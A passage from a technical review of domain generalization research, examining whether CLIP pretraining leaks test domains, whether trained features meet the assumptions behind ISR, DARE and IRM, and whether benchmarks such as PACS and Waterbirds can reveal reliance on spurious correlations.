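Retraining CLIP on controlled data gives more direct evidence. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, had near-duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set.

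They then combined a deduplicated version of LAION with ImageNet and removed every image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. This eliminated 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP network trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the removal. They estimated that a network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, would score about 14%. Near-duplicates therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

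This reply to the leakage objection was incomplete, because removing the sketches most similar to the test images still leaves many others from which a network can learn the style. Some of the same researchers addressed this a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most heavily filtered training set were renditions.

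They used the classifier to build a set of 57 million photographs, then trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on other sets of the same size. The table gives percent accuracy on test sets after they removed images of the wrong kind. The rendition tests include five of DomainNet's six domains.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
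| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The middle row is the important control because it has the same number of images and differs only in the 13 million renditions. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to hold for larger ones. They conclude that this directly challenges the 2023 finding. CLIP generalizes somewhat from photographs alone, but much less than its usual scores suggest.

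This objection weakens the experiments but not the theorems about environments, because the theorems take the features as given. A classifier trained on three PACS domains with CLIP features benefits from labelled images in those three domains and from captioned images in many more, probably including the fourth. Its accuracy therefore can't show that three environments are enough.

### Proposals for a fairer test

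Yu and colleagues recommend starting from self-supervised pretraining or from random weights. With self-supervised networks, linear probing no longer beat finetuning, which they interpret as a sign of less leakage. But linear probing may have lost its advantage because some of these networks had poor features for the task. On one of them, it reached only 7.5% on Office-Home. Self-supervised training also still uses the images, so it can leak information about the test domain even without the labels.

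They also found that the ranking of the ten algorithms after self-supervised pretraining was closer to their ranking when trained from scratch (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60) than the ranking after supervised pretraining was (0.26). With ten algorithms, even 0.60 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

They also propose evaluating each trained model on several unseen domains, which makes it harder to tune the settings to one of them. In their experiments, using two test domains instead of one reduced the advantage of choosing settings on test data by between 24% and 53%.

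Teterwak and colleagues keep CLIP, which they consider more realistic, and change the test data. They found that an image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION only weakly predicted accuracy after finetuning. Alignment, which measures how similar CLIP's features for the image are to its features for the correct class name before finetuning, was a much better predictor. They therefore split the DomainBed images into high-alignment and low-alignment sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last row shows a network trained on all the domains, including the test domain.

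| Method | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without finetuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining instead of learning new features that generalize. The drop on low-alignment images supports this, but some of those images are just hard to classify. Alignment tends to be lower when the object is small, and even the network trained on the test domain lost 15 points on them. Although the researchers call the low-alignment set "out-of-pretraining", they make no assumption about why alignment is low, so the images may well resemble ones that CLIP has seen. They also placed the boundary between the two sets where accuracy began to rise, which helps make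 the difference look large.

Whether overlap is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. For someone who needs a classifier that works on sketches, a model already trained on millions of them is a good solution. Yu and colleagues recommend the strongest available pretraining when test performance is the only goal. Overlap helps less in specialized fields such as medicine, where varied data are expensive to collect and often private.

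The wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita illustrate what happens when pretraining helps little. On the low-alignment images, CLIP without finetuning scored 4.5%, ERM 16.5% and the best method 24.9%, while the network also trained on the test location reached 83.2%. Teterwak and colleagues did not include IRM, ISR or DARE in this comparison.

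## Do the features of trained networks satisfy the assumptions?

The few-environment guarantees cover a trained network only if its frozen features behave like the inputs in the proofs. Researchers can't check this directly, because the invariant and spurious features in the linear Gaussian model are hidden. But each assumption implies something measurable about averages, covariances or classifiers.

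### Linear mixing

If features are a linear mix of invariant and spurious parts, a given change of background in a Waterbirds image shifts the features by the same vector regardless of which bird is shown. Last-layer retraining gives some indirect support for this, since Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a linear classifier on Waterbirds features and it worked well in every group. However, that result requires only one direction in feature space that separates the bird classes in every group, while the linear-mix assumption covers all directions.

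Another relevant quantity is the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface near which the data lie. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reviews earlier measurements in which the intrinsic dimension of the final features was at most a tenth of their nominal dimension. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, that would mean about 200 or fewer. The intrinsic dimension fell during training as test accuracy rose, but not when the labels were noisy.

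A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply linear mixing, because the surface the features lie on can be curved. A helix, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1 but extends in three directions. If PCA needed many more directions than the intrinsic dimension to describe a network's features, this would suggest that the surface is curved and count against a linear model with few hidden features.

### Gaussian classes

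The features of trained networks are not exactly Gaussian. A ResNet-50's last hidden layer averages values that are never negative, but a Gaussian variable can take any value. A class such as waterbirds also covers many species, which may form separate clusters.

Non-Gaussian features are probably the least worrying violation. ISR-Mean finds spurious directions from averages alone and ISR-Cov from covariances alone, so neither needs Gaussian data for that step. The Gaussian assumption matters for the final classifier because it ensures that a linear rule is optimal. ISR-Cov's assumption that all spurious features in an environment share one variance is much more restrictive.

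DARE requires less, because it allows the hidden features to have a different distribution in each domain, provided that the covariance exists. Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula for the classification solution assumes Gaussian features, but they found that it holds approximately when the features are independent and symmetric.

### Invariant features with a fixed distribution

ISR needs some combinations of features to have the same distribution in every environment, within each class. The full feature vector does not meet this condition. In *Dual-Stage Invariant Continual Learning under Extreme Visual Sparsity* (2026), a classifier trained on a network's features identified which of two image domains an example came from with 97.3% to 98.0% accuracy across the three pairs of domains.

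This result is compatible with the model, in which spurious features should reveal the domain. If two domains have means four standard deviations apart along a single direction, a classifier can separate them with 97.7% accuracy, even if every other direction is invariant. The accuracy is also a poor measure of the size of the shift. It barely changed across the three pairs, while another measure of the difference between the feature distributions varied fivefold.

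A better test would remove the directions that ISR identifies as spurious, then train a separate domain classifier for each class on the remaining features. A single classifier for all classes could exploit differences in class frequencies between domains. Accuracy above chance would show that the remaining features are not invariant, while chance accuracy would be encouraging, though the features could still vary in a new domain.

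### How many directions the averages can reveal

Class averages from E environments and k classes can reveal at most (E−1)k spurious directions. Wang and colleagues base their proof for ISR-Multiclass on this number. The averages can reach this maximum only if each class shifts differently between environments. If sketching an object moved the features of dogs, horses and houses by the same vector, every class would reveal the same directions.

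| Dataset | Training environments | Classes | Directions if classes shift independently | Directions if all classes shift alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| VLCS | 3 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| PACS | 3 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Office-Home | 3 | 65 | 130 | 2 |
| DomainNet | 5 | 345 | 1,380 | 4 |

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which exceeds even the highest number of environments. This does not refute the methods, because the theorems depend on the number of spurious directions, and most of the 2,048 directions may be invariant or contain almost no variation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many directions are spurious in real networks.

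Most of the spurious variation may also lie in a few directions, so missing the others might do little harm. Rosenfeld and colleagues' error bound reflects this by using the effective rank instead of the ordinary rank.

Holding out a domain would show whether real shifts have this structure. For each class, a researcher would calculate how the average features move from the training domains to the held-out domain, then measure how much of this movement lies outside the directions found in training. In the earlier example with two spurious features and two training environments, 69% of the squared length of the movement from the first environment to the third lies outside the one direction that ISR-Mean finds. On PACS, a movement in a random direction would have less than 1% of its squared length inside the span of 14 directions, so finding most of the real movement there would be strong evidence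 that the spurious variation has low rank.

Sampling noise makes all the averages differ a little, so counting the directions in which they differ will almost always give the maximum rank on real data. Researchers could estimate the noise by randomly splitting one domain in two and comparing the averages of the halves.

*Subspace Representations for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in 3-D Surface Inspection* (2026) uses a similar measurement for a different classifier, which is trained on synthetic scans to find defects in real ones. The method fits a subspace to the frozen features of each class and assigns a new example to the nearest subspace. If the change of domain moves the features by δ, the distance to a subspace changes by at most ‖(I−P)δ‖, where P is the projection onto that subspace, so only the part of the shift outside the subspace can affect the distance.

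The paper divides the resulting bound by the standard deviation of the classifier's margin in the training domain and calls this ratio leakage. A value below 1 means the shift moves the decision threshold by less than that standard deviation. Calculating leakage requires only unlabelled scans of defect-free surfaces, so a user can do it before deployment.

The same idea would work for ISR-Mean. Its classifier's weights w are perpendicular to the removed directions, so a shift δ changes the score by w·(I−P)δ, where P now projects onto those directions. Comparing this change with the normal spread of scores would show whether the missed directions affect predictions.

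Some evidence suggests that new domains are hard to predict from the training domains. When Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated the new domain's mean instead of making the classifier ignore it, accuracy was substantially worse. They attribute this to large differences between the domains' means. But the result doesn't show how many directions the means differ in.

### The mismatch in Waterbirds

In the linear Gaussian model, the spurious features have mean y·μ_e, so their mean changes sign with the label. Waterbirds does not fit this model when the background defines the environment, as in the ISR experiments. Every image in the water environment has a water background, whichever type of bird it shows, so the background gives no information about the label within that environment. This mismatch and the consequences described below are inferences from the definitions, not experimental findings.

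The correlation in Waterbirds comes instead from label frequencies, which the model assumes are the same in every environment. Waterbirds make up 85% of the training images with water backgrounds but 1.6% of those with land backgrounds.

This creates a problem for IRM. For a classifier that uses only the bird, the best intercept in each environment is the log-odds of a waterbird there, which is 1.75 on water and −4.13 on land. No single intercept is optimal in both, so this classifier fails IRM's condition. If the network also has a feature b that equals 1 for water and −1 for land, adding 2.94b − 1.19 to the score for the bird gives the correct intercept in both environments. Only the classifier that uses the background then satisfies IRM's condition. Giving the two classes equal weight within each environment would fix the problem.

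ISR-Mean avoids the problem in its search for spurious directions because it compares averages within one class. In the earlier example with a missing group, the bird feature has mean 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background feature has mean 2 on water and −2 on land. Comparing averages within one class there gives exactly the background direction.

Averaging all the birds in each environment would not work. The averages would be about (0.70, 2) on water and (−0.97, −2) on land, which differ by (1.67, 4). Removing that direction would also remove part of the bird feature.

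Even if ISR-Mean finds the right direction, the theorem's conclusion does not follow. The final classifier is fitted to the pooled data, in which 23% of the images show waterbirds, so its intercept favours landbirds on both backgrounds and is not optimal for either.

Wang and colleagues called the sign-change assumption unnecessary and dropped it from their later multiclass model. That model allows both types of bird to have the same background features, which removes the first mismatch. But it still draws the labels from a single distribution, so the mismatch in label frequencies remains. CelebA and MultiNLI have the same structure as Waterbirds, since the spurious attribute also defines their environments.

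To test this account, a researcher could calculate the shift from land to water separately for waterbirds and for landbirds, then compare the directions. The original model predicts opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. If the background has the same effect on every image, the similarity should be close to 1. A value near zero would suggest that the network represents the background differently for the two types of bird, in which case removing the direction found in one class might not help the other.

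### DARE's own checks

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested two of DARE's assumptions on finetuned ResNet-50 features. To test the first, which concerns the covariance adjustment, they compared Ŵ, the average of the training domains' whitening matrices, with W, the whitening matrix calculated from the test domain's own features. They measured the error as ‖Ŵ−W‖²/‖W‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

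The second check was to fit a separate linear classifier to each domain and measure the cosine similarity between the weights for the same class in different domains. If DARE's model held exactly, the similarity after whitening would be 1 with unlimited data. The table gives the range of errors over test domains, the average similarities, and DARE's accuracy gain over ERM.

| Benchmark | Error of the adjustment | Similarity without whitening | Similarity with whitening | Accuracy gain |
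|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.019–0.040 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 3.2 points |
| PACS | 0.016–0.217 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.0 points |
| VLCS | 0.029–0.094 | 0.27 | 0.65 | −0.2 points |

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the adjustment errors consistently small, except on the sketches in PACS, where they see room for improvement. But their measure is squared, and taking the square root gives relative errors of 13% to 31% for most domains and 47% for sketches.

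The errors may also look small because the researchers mixed each covariance matrix with the identity matrix. Directions with almost no variation then get the same large value in every whitening matrix, and they can dominate the comparison.

As an extreme example of this effect, suppose the training domains vary only along the same 50 directions, the test domain varies only along 50 others, and the variance is 10 along each of these directions. The training domains then give no information about how the test domain varies. Yet with the 10% identity weight used on these benchmarks, the error would be 0.04, as low as on Office-Home. Measuring the error only along directions in which the test features vary substantially would be more informative.

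The classifiers became more similar after whitening on every benchmark. This is evidence that whitening makes the domains more compatible, but it does not explain DARE's accuracy. Similarity rose most on VLCS, where DARE did no better than ERM, and least on Office-Home, where DARE gained most.

Some of the increase may also come from rescaling the features. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 in both domains, and the two classifiers have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −0.92, although they make nearly the same predictions because the second feature hardly varies. After whitening, the weights become (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), and the similarity rises to 0.995 even though the domains have identical covariances. Whitening all the domains with one pooled matrix would show how much of the increase comes from rescaling.

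DARE's guarantee is strongest if all domains vary along the same directions, which CPCNet also assumes. Chen and Seghouane tested flower measurements, with three iris species as the domains and four features, and reported a misfit of 65.2, where zero would mean that the species share their directions exactly. The standard statistical test for this model, with 12 degrees of freedom here, rejects the assumption at the 5% level for any value above about 21, so even this small dataset does not fit the model.

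### Too few examples to estimate covariances

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land provide fewer than 115,000 feature values to estimate them from.

This is a particular problem for ISR-Cov. Without compression, the estimated covariance matrices for waterbirds on land and on water have ranks of at most 55 and 1,056. Their difference therefore has a rank of at most 1,111, so the matrices do not differ along at least 937 directions. ISR-Cov would classify these directions as invariant only because no waterbird in the training set varies along them.

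Compressing the features first, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem but still leaves the covariance estimates noisy. Suppose they had kept 100 directions, and the true variance were 1 along each in both environments. Random matrix theory predicts that the variances estimated from 56 images would range from zero to about 5.5 along the estimated matrix's principal directions. With the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water, the range would be about 0.5 to 1.7. The two estimated matrices would look very different even though the true covariances were identical. Keeping only 10 directions would narrow the range for the 56 images to about 0.3 to 2.0, but might discard information about the bird.

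ISR-Cov outperformed ISR-Mean on networks finetuned on Waterbirds, but this is weak evidence for ISR-Cov's variance assumption, because tuning the number of directions to remove could produce a helpful projection even if the assumption were false.

Averages are easier to estimate. In the same example with 100 directions, the difference between the two waterbird averages has a random error of length about 1.4. If the true background shift has length 4, the estimated direction is about 19 degrees off. Using landbirds, whose smaller group has 184 images, reduces this angle to about 11 degrees. Landbirds are therefore the better choice for ISR-Mean if the background affects both types of bird in the same way.

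CPCNet has a similar problem during training. It compresses features to 256 dimensions, but each batch has only 32 images per domain, so each domain's covariance matrix has rank at most 31. Chen and Seghouane note that the classical method for finding shared directions requires at least as many examples as dimensions.

The number of examples DARE needs also depends on how unevenly the features vary. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem for unlabelled test data requires a sample size proportional to d²·λ_max/λ_min³, where d is the number of features and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest variances along the principal directions. If the smallest variance falls by a factor of 10, the required sample size rises by a factor of 1,000. Features that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace have almost no variance in many directions. This makes it more plausible that a few environments can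 reveal all the spurious directions, but makes whitening much less reliable.

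## Do the benchmarks pose the problem that the guarantees address?

The benchmarks pose this problem only in part. The guarantees limit the error in the worst environment, which may be one where a spurious correlation has reversed. Multi-domain benchmarks such as PACS report average accuracy over a few fixed domains, and researchers have found little sign of such reversals in them. The subpopulation benchmarks measure accuracy on examples where the correlation is reversed, but every group in their test data also appears in training.

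*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) places IRM among the approaches that bound the error on a single unseen domain with "the most pathological distribution shift". A benchmark with four domains is unlikely to contain that domain. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *NICO++*, describe the usual practice of holding out one domain at a time as a compromise researchers make because they have so few domains. According to Dong and colleagues, measurements made for NICO++ showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

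### Worst-case and average accuracy

A small example shows when it helps to drop a spurious feature. Suppose an invariant feature and a spurious feature both have variance 1 and a mean close to 1 for y = +1 in every training environment. The means change sign for y = −1, and the classes are equally common. ERM gives the two features equal weight, while the optimal invariant predictor uses only the invariant feature.

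If the spurious mean in a new environment is m, ERM's accuracy is Φ((1 + m)/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The invariant predictor's accuracy is always Φ(1), or 84.1%. The table also includes a classifier that gives the spurious feature half the weight of the invariant one.

| Spurious mean at test time | Invariant predictor | Half weight on the spurious feature | ERM |
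|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

ERM and the invariant predictor perform equally well when 1 + m = √2, or m ≈ 0.41. The invariant predictor therefore performs better once the correlation falls below about 41% of its strength in training, even if the correlation doesn't reverse.

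The break-even point depends on how informative the spurious feature was in training. If its training mean were 3 instead of 1, ERM would be better until the mean fell to 0.72, or 24% of its training strength. But if the mean fully reversed to −3, ERM's accuracy would fall to 0.6%.

Averaging accuracy over test domains can hide ERM's failure in domains where the spurious correlation is reversed. Suppose the spurious mean is −1 in these reversed domains and 1 in the rest. ERM has higher average accuracy than the invariant predictor if fewer than 19% of the domains are reversed. With one reversed domain out of six, ERM averages 85.1% and the invariant predictor 84.1%, although ERM does no better than chance in the reversed domain.

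### New kinds of input and changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two ways test data can differ from training data. In diversity shift, some features appear only in the training data or only in the test data. In correlation shift, the same features appear in both, but their relation to the label changes. The distinction is still in use, for example in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026).

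Let p and q be the probabilities in the training and test data, and let z be the features that do not determine the label. S is the set of values of z that occur in only one of the two datasets, and T is the set of values that occur in both. Ye and colleagues define

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. For example, suppose half of all digits are red and half are green, and colour matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test data. The correlation shift is then 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If all the test digits were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1.

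In the linear Gaussian model, every feature value is possible in every environment, so by this definition only correlation shift can occur. But correlation shift alone doesn't make a feature worth dropping. If colour matched the label 90% of the time in the training data and 80% in the test data, the correlation shift would be 0.1, but colour could still help predict the label.

To estimate the two shifts on real images, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training examples from test examples, given both the image and its label. They estimated the densities of the training and test data over the network's features. Where one density was close to zero, they counted the difference between the two as diversity shift. As a check, they varied the correlation between colour and label in the Coloured MNIST test data. The estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to zero as that correlation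 approached the one in training.

Most datasets showed mainly one kind of shift. It was diversity shift in PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and the tumour dataset Camelyon17, and correlation shift in Coloured MNIST, a modified CelebA and NICO, which has photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts. Some variants of ImageNet showed both.

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other algorithms, using the same number of tuning runs for each. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of these 16 algorithms. VREx penalizes differences in error between training environments, MMD matches feature distributions across those environments, and RSC suppresses, during training, the features that the network relies on most.

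| Algorithm | Average of the four diversity-shift datasets | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| VREx | 70.0 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| GroupDRO | 68.9 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| MMD | 69.7 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| RSC | 71.1 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |

No algorithm was consistently better than ERM on both kinds of dataset. IRM doubled ERM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST, where the correlation reverses, but it was slightly worse than ERM on CelebA and not clearly better on NICO. Ye and colleagues conclude that most current algorithms are still vulnerable to spurious correlations. They chose the settings for Coloured MNIST and CelebA using test-domain data, so IRM's gain may not be achievable in practice.

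Ye and colleagues also ranked the algorithms by whether their accuracy fell outside ERM's standard error on each dataset. This ranking can be misleading, because ERM's standard error on PACS was 0.0, so a gain of 0.1 points counted as a win. MMD also tied for first place on the diversity-shift datasets, although its average accuracy was 0.8 points below ERM's.

A reversal tests a guarantee only if it is also absent from the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested this by adding a training domain to Coloured MNIST. When colour in the added domain was correlated with the label in the usual direction, the baseline methods still did much worse in the reversed domain than in the others. Most of that difference disappeared when the correlation in the added domain was reversed.

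Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI resemble this easier case because their rare groups appear in the training data. PACS and Office-Home test on a domain absent from the training data, but with no known reversal. Coloured MNIST has both a new domain and a reversal, but it is artificial.

### When can a benchmark reveal reliance on spurious features?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition: the spurious correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In the numerical example, weak enough means a spurious mean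 below 0.41.

Researchers usually don't know which features are spurious, so they can't check this condition directly. Salaudeen and colleagues instead test many models and look at how accuracy on the training distribution relates to accuracy on the test domain. On many benchmarks the two rise together, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If spurious features did serious harm, the models that used them most would tend to do better in the training domains and worse in the test domain.

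In the example, the three classifiers have the same order of accuracy as in training when the spurious mean is 0.8, so accuracy is on the line. When the mean is −1, the order reverses. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, and they call a benchmark misspecified if the pattern remains.

In an audit of datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, including the text dataset CivilComments, most datasets showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were well specified. On the others, a method could lose accuracy by successfully ignoring spurious features. This would help explain why well-tuned ERM is so hard to beat on DomainBed.

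Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of what such benchmarks can miss. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change some correlations but not others.

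Accuracy on the line is not a perfect test, because models also differ in overall quality. Suppose a stronger network represents the invariant feature with a mean of 2 instead of 1, and also uses the spurious feature. Its accuracy would be 98.7% in training and 91.0% after the spurious feature reverses. A weaker network that ignores the spurious feature would score 84.1% in both cases. Training and test accuracy would rise together across these two networks, although the stronger one could reach 97.7% after the reversal by dropping the spurious feature.

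*Accuracy on the wrong line* reports that noisy data and irrelevant features can also be enough to make the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. A benchmark without accuracy on the line is a promising candidate, but researchers still need to identify what changed.

### Harmful correlations hidden by averages

A benchmark can be misspecified as a whole and still contain many examples on which spurious features do harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

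1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains.
2. Record which test-domain examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which the models that do best in the training domains tend to do worst.
4. Check the result on models that the search did not use.

The table shows the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower between the two accuracies.

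| Test domain | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, different demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
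| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Across all the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86, but on the selected 77% it was −0.60. A higher share of the selected X-rays came from patients with certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs. In Terra Incognita, the excluded photographs tended to show animals such as bobcats in the centre and in daylight, while the selected ones showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras.

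These subsets are not just collections of hard examples. The correlation was near zero on the examples that the models misclassified most often and positive, as usual, on random subsets. The check on separate models also makes chance an unlikely explanation.

However, a negative correlation does not prove that a spurious feature caused it. If some test labels are wrong, better models will disagree with those labels more often, which produces the same pattern. The low share for PACS also fits the view that its sketches mainly test new kinds of input.

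Comparing ERM with ISR and DARE on such subsets would be useful but not sufficient. OODSelect picks examples on which the models with the highest training-domain accuracy do badly, which could unfairly favor methods with lower training-domain accuracy. A fair comparison would use new data from the same conditions, such as all infrared photographs, regardless of how earlier models had classified them.

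### Do causal features generalize better?

The argument for invariant features is often causal. If a feature causes the outcome and the mechanism stays the same, a predictor based on that feature should work in new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tabular prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

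The test is easier to run on tabular data than on photographs, because each feature has a known meaning. Nastl and Hardt used earlier research to divide the features into groups. For diabetes prediction, for example, they classified education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. They called obesity and diet "arguably causal", because diabetes can also affect them, and high blood pressure anti-causal, meaning that diabetes is one of its causes.

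The main comparison included about 42,000 models, with settings chosen using data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and test domains, up to the margin of error. Models trained on the arguably causal features, which included the causal ones, also did better than models trained on the causal features alone.

Causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains either. In 7 of the 16 tasks, this loss was significantly smaller for models with all the features. Causal features had the advantage only in predicting hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

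The result is partly due to how little information the causal features contained, since a small set of features can predict poorly even if it is perfectly stable. Only 4 of the 25 features for diabetes were causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models that used only causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome.

Nastl and Hardt also ran an experiment that is more informative about methods that remove features. They trained models on 500 random subsets of the features in each task. If one feature's relation to the outcome had reversed in the test domain, many subsets without it could have beaten the full set, but almost no subset did. The exception was the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where accuracy improved without the feature for the skill being tested. That feature is almost certainly causal, so the exception does not favour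 causal predictors.

Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM and related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None improved on an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features. They claim that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, not that the theory is wrong. In their synthetic experiments, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

They suggest one reason why using all the features works. If the domains are only reweighted versions of one another, and the weights depend only on the features, then people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in every domain. The best classifier in one domain is therefore also the best in the others, and removing features can only discard information.

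#### Replies to the result

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three tasks with especially large differences between causal and full models. Many features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relations to the outcome, while the relations of many non-causal features barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables affected both the features and the outcome.

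They also simulated data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of other features, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better. When s changed to −1, the model with only x did better.

If x and r are independent, the break-even point follows from the equation. Let V be the variance of b·r. Apart from the noise, the full model's squared error is (1 − s)²·V and the causal model's is s²·V, so the two are equal at s = ½ for any V. As in the classification example, the relation has to lose more than half of its strength before dropping r helps. The simulation confirms that causal features can generalize better, but it does not show that such large changes are common.

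*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues) attributes the original result to hidden variables that affect both the features and the outcome and that change between domains. For example, suppose the data omit regional wages, which affect both education and income. The relation between education and income then differs between regions. Rent does not cause a person's income, but it provides information about regional wages, so including it can make the prediction more stable across regions.

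Reddy and colleagues prove that adding such informative features makes the inputs differ more between environments, even within a class, but makes the relation between inputs and outcome differ less. ISR-Mean could therefore remove rent as spurious, even though rent helps correct for the hidden change.

They compared several methods on the feature groups from Nastl and Hardt. The table gives accuracy in the test domains in percent.

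| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strictly causal features did worst with every method, but the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set with three of the five methods. The choice of method mattered more. With all the features, IRM was about 8 points worse than an ordinary neural network and 12 points worse than XGBoost.

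### Rare reversals or missing tests?

One explanation for ERM's strength on these benchmarks is that real shifts rarely reverse a correlation. If so, the guarantees protect against a rare event. In the numerical example, this protection lowers accuracy by 8 points in an ordinary environment and raises it by 34 points in a reversed one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often reversals happen and how much harm they do. An 8-point loss may be too much for a photo-sorting app but acceptable for a diagnostic tool that would otherwise fail completely at some hospitals.

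The tabular results are the best evidence for this reading, because they cover 16 tasks with natural differences between domains, and almost none of the ways of dropping features helped. But the tasks are not a random sample of real deployments, so we can't infer from them how often reversals occur in, for instance, medical images.

Alternatively, the benchmarks may leave out the shifts that matter. The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues and the chest X-ray subsets support this reading. Averages over whole test domains hide groups of examples on which otherwise better models do worse, and these groups can be large.

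The readings are compatible, since reversals could be uncommon overall but concentrated in certain applications. Neither reading is evidence that the methods with guarantees would succeed where a reversal does occur. A good method may show no gain over ERM because the benchmark is misspecified, but a bad method would show no gain either. Outside synthetic data, IRM has performed poorly under correlation shift, as its results on CelebA and NICO show. A user who adopts such a method may therefore accept its drawbacks without gaining protection against reversals.
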